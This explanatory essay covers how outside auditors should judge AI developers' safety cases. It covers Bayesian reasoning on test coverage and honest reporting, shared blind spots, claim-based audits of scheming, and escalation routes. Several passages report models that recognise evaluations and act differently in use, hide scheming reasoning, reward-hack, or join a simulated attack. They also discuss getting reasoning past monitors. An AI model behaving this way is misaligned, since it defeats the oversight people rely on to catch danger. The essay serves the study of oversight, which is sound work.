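A real danger can be missing from a report because the tests missed it, or because the company found it and kept quiet. Let *c* be the chance that the developer's tests find a danger that exists, and *h* the chance that the developer reports what it finds. If the danger exists, the chance of a clean report is 1 − *ch*. If it does not, assume that the chance is 0.95, since tests sometimes raise false alarms. An auditor who starts with a 10% chance of danger should then put it at:

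0.1 × (1 − *ch*) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − *ch*) + 0.9 × 0.95]

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and treating *c* as competence and *h* as integrity is an interpretation. Benevolence has no symbol, but a company that cares little about the public may give its testers too little time, which lowers *c*, or build riskier models, which raises the 10%.

With *c* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.95, a clean report lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 1.7%. If the same company reports only 60% of what it finds (*h* = 0.6), the chance falls only to about 5.1%. The chance is also about 5.1% for a company with *c* = 0.6 and *h* = 0.9, because *ch* is 0.54 in both cases.

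A model can be acceptable at 1.7% but not at 5.1%. To stay below Clymer and colleagues' example threshold of 0.1%, a developer would have to show that the danger, if real, had less than a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe in the first case and less than a 2% chance in the other two.

The clean report can't tell the auditor whether the company has weak tests or hides results, but the remedies are very different:

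| What the auditor has, all of it clean | Weak tests, open reporting (*c* = 0.6, *h* = 0.9) | Good tests, selective reporting (*c* = 0.9, *h* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's report | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| A report based on tests that miss nothing | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| The records of every test the developer ran | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| The report and an outside test with its own blind spots | 1.7% | 1.7% |
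| The report and an outside test with the developer's blind spots | 4.9% | 2.5% |

Perfecting a company's tests or completing its records does little good if the problem lies in the other one. An auditor who doesn't know whether the company hides 40% of what it finds or its tests miss 40% of dangers can run an outside test. If that test catches 70% of dangers, with the same 5% false alarm rate, a clean result brings the probability of danger from 5.1% back down to about 1.7%.

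### When two clean tests count as little more than one

That last calculation assumes that the two tests fail independently, meaning that the outside test is just as likely to catch a real danger whether or not the developer's tests caught it. In the bottom row of the table, the outside test instead catches 70% of the dangers that the developer's tests can find and none of the others. It then still helps if the developer hides results, but is almost useless if the developer's tests are weak.

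Blind spots can overlap because the model recognises tests. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that a model that can deceive people and tell when it is being evaluated could look harmless in every evaluation and behave differently in use. Two teams testing it separately would then both be falsely reassured. Testing too late can also create a shared blind spot. Charnock and colleagues describe how scheming can increase during training and then become hidden, as the model learns to leave its reasoning unstated or phrase it innocently. Internal and external teams that test only the finished model would both miss this.

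Who the tester appears to be may also affect a model's answers. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) describes an August study in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work for an AI laboratory. An auditor embedded at a developer and using a company laptop might look like an employee to the model, and so get the same cautious answers as the company's own testers.

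However, different tests do not always have the same blind spots. Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus, which sought rewards in unintended ways. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment, but in a different kind of test, a simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the model showed a strong tendency to join in. An auditor therefore gains more from designing a different test than from repeating the developer's. Auditors can further reduce the overlap in blind spots by testing versions of the model saved during training or by examining its internal workings.

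The formula also assumes that the company is equally likely to report every danger it finds. A company may be most tempted to hide the worst ones, because they would delay a release the longest. If the auditor estimates *h* from minor findings, the estimate could be too high for the most serious ones.

### Separate verdicts

Nobody can measure *c* and *h* precisely for a real developer, so an auditor shouldn't publish a figure such as 5.1% as if it were a result. But the auditor can tell readers which doubts affect the answer. This takes at least three separate verdicts on whether the conclusion is true, whether the argument supports it, and whether the developer was candid. METR already separates the first two.

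For Heron, the invented chat model, the main parts could read like this:

| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | We do not accept that Heron is unable to coach a beginner. It gave dangerous help in 4 of 50 trials. |
| Argument | The chemists' questions test recall. They would not support the claim even if the 4 answers had never happened. |
| Candour | The safety case states that testing raised no major concerns. A tester recorded the 4 answers, and her manager's summary called such help rare. We found no sign that the executive who signed the case had seen the figure. |
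| Not checked | We did not confirm that the website runs the model we tested. The company refused our request for the March logs. |
| Residual doubts | Testers tried only requests in English. The company accepts this doubt until it tests other languages in June. We think June is too late. |

The wording on candour describes what each person did and leaves readers to judge whether it was honest. It also lets the company dispute a specific fact. "We found no evidence of dishonesty" would be much less useful, because an auditor could write it whether they had read every message or none.

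When giving a verdict on a safety case's conclusion, an auditor who has seen only test scores should report the scores, and say "safer" only after checking that the tests measure the danger in question. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. It adds that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

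*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) is a good starting point for the list of what was not checked. It argues that regulation should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include the assumptions that the developer has thought of every serious route to harm, that the test tasks are a fair substitute for the real danger, and that testers drew out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart thought many such assumptions could not yet be well justified. An auditor could mark each one as checked, partly checked or taken on trust.

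Gaps in the audit team belong on the list too. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members understands. If nobody on the Heron audit team has worked in a chemistry laboratory, readers should know that before they rely on the team's view of the chemists' questions.

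Some findings are easy to leave out of the final report. Charnock and colleagues warn of pressure to omit a near miss because it caused no harm, even if it exposed an important weakness. They also want reports to list the recommendations that the developer has not yet acted on. Disagreements between auditors are also likely to be lost. If two auditors think a risk is negligible and a third thinks it serious, a rating of "low to moderate" would describe none of their views. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including researchers and heads of evaluation organisations, asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's employees.

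### Apollo's proposal: verify or falsify stated claims

An auditor can word a verdict precisely only if the developer has made a precise claim. In September, Apollo Research proposed basing embedded evaluations on such claims. Under its principles, the developer states its safety claims, the evaluator tries to verify or falsify each one, and the public gets a report. Apollo described the principles as a minimal starting point, with many adapted from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

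The next day, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned or under control. A version of these claims is now the basis of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, whose announcement Mowshowitz quotes. The last column gives invented examples of evidence against each claim.

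| Apollo's claim in October | The claim in OpenAI's announcement | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | The same | A training task that rewarded the model for switching off a monitor |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion | Strong tests do not elicit subversion | A test in which the model tries it |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment | Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One attempt in the company's logs |
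| Subversive reasoning would be detected | Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A planted example that gets past the monitors (October), or that no monitor could have caught (November) |

Small changes of wording alter what a verdict would mean. The October version of the claim about tests is partly about the model's tendencies. The November version is only about test results, which makes it easier to verify but less informative, particularly if the model can recognise a test. The change from "detected" to "detectable" matters more, because reasoning can be detectable in principle even if nobody is reading it. This may just be loose editing, and Apollo Research also uses "detectable" in its announcement of the pilot. But "verified" beside the later claim would not necessarily mean that OpenAI's monitors would catch a plot.

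Some of these claims are also much easier to falsify than to verify. A single transcript can disprove the claim that models never attempted subversion. But if an auditor reads a random sample of 3,000 tasks out of 2 million and finds no attempt, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which still allows for up to about 2,000 attempts. If the logs are incomplete, as they were after the Hugging Face break-in, even that conclusion covers only the recorded tasks. The verdict should therefore say "we found no attempts in 3,000 randomly chosen tasks" and treat the claim of "never" as unverified.

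A claim-based audit needs a third result for claims the auditor could neither verify nor falsify. Apollo's reports on its safety pilot with OpenAI will include the questions it could not assess, and there may be several. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. An unresolved claim should count against the safety case, since readers should treat a system as unsafe until the developer has shown otherwise. If it counted as neutral, a developer could avoid a bad verdict by restricting access.

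The other weakness of the design is that a developer could state only the claims it expects to pass. Apollo's fixed list of four claims reduces this problem for scheming, but it doesn't cover other dangers, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. An auditor should report which important claims the developer declined to make.

### Cotra's objection: publish the evidence first

Cotra thinks that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". She finds companies' claims too loose to verify, and points out that no company has made a set of public claims about losing control of AI that covers all the important questions. She thinks outside investigators would do more good now by working like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, finding creative ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible, though she does not oppose audits of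 safety cases in principle.

Cotra accepts that readers will have to trust investigators not to lie. They should not also have to trust the investigators' judgement on hard scientific questions, because they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view. She expects three benefits:

- Companies could copy each other's safety methods. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details privately, so they learn mostly from what others publish.
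- Scientists outside the industry could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company staff from moving fast.
- Outsiders could evaluate the evaluators. If an auditor publishes only a general judgement, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one.

Her example is the investigation that METR, where she works, and Redwood Research conducted into the Hugging Face break-in. Their report included an appendix on methods, but not the prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

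Others share her doubts about the science. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days after Cotra's essay, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. AISI has said the science is too new for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. But it also considered them a useful way to verify companies' claims about capabilities and safety, which is closer to Apollo's position.

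Cotra's objection is weaker for narrow claims about what happened, as it is for promises about procedure. For example, records can establish whether a training run penalised the model for writing about deception. Apollo's claims about training and internal use are partly of this kind.

Board members and officials have to decide whether to allow a release, and few of them can interpret hundreds of pages of transcripts. If an auditor publishes the evidence without a verdict, the developer will tell them what it means. Auditors also can't publish everything, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment showed, and Cotra acknowledges that redactions make full transparency impossible. Her first benefit also depends on the subject, because the world becomes safer when a rival copies a better monitor but may not when it copies a faster research method.

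The two approaches are more compatible than the disagreement suggests, since Apollo also wants public reports. An auditor can give verdicts on the claims that are precise enough, publish the evidence for them, and present everything else as open research questions.

### Who has to hear the verdict, and what they can do

A well-worded verdict achieves little if nobody with power over the model reads it. Charnock and colleagues compare three people or bodies to whom an auditor could escalate a serious concern:

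| Recipient | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Review the findings and oversee the company's response | May want to play down bad news, or lack the authority to impose a costly fix |
| The board or another oversight body | Require managers to act | Needs real independence and real power over management |
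| A government body | Investigate, require repairs or impose other measures, depending on its legal powers | The prospect may deter companies from accepting voluntary audits |

They recommend that companies set up the first two now and add government later, for particularly serious concerns that those two have failed to address. The senior employee should be formally accountable for the response, and the company should publish which recommendations it will adopt, by when, and why it rejects the rest. An auditor on a short visit may never learn whether the company fixed a problem, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent presence.

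They leave open what should trigger escalation. The contract could name a trigger and a deadline. For example, an auditor who finds Heron's 4 dangerous answers while the model is on a public website might have to tell the safety officer the same day, and the board if the company has not acted within a week. Waiting for the quarterly report would leave the public exposed for months.

Auditors also need a way to bypass managers who don't want to pass on a message. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered contact with boards and protection from retaliation, including lawsuits. Transluce has part of this at OpenAI. It takes disputes about access or redactions to its contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and it can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted findings,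 so its members can't later say that managers kept the details from them, but they decide whether to act on the findings.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a separate, largely unredacted report for government. The auditor's contract would specify how serious a concern must be to be reported, which body receives the report and what the auditor must still redact. They also want the contract to preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights, in case the agreed route fails.

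The choice of government body matters because these bodies have very different powers. The EU's AI Office could restrict Heron, while the attorney general of Illinois could only sue. CAISSI, the American federal testing centre, could test the model and confirm the danger, but could only ask the developer to address it.
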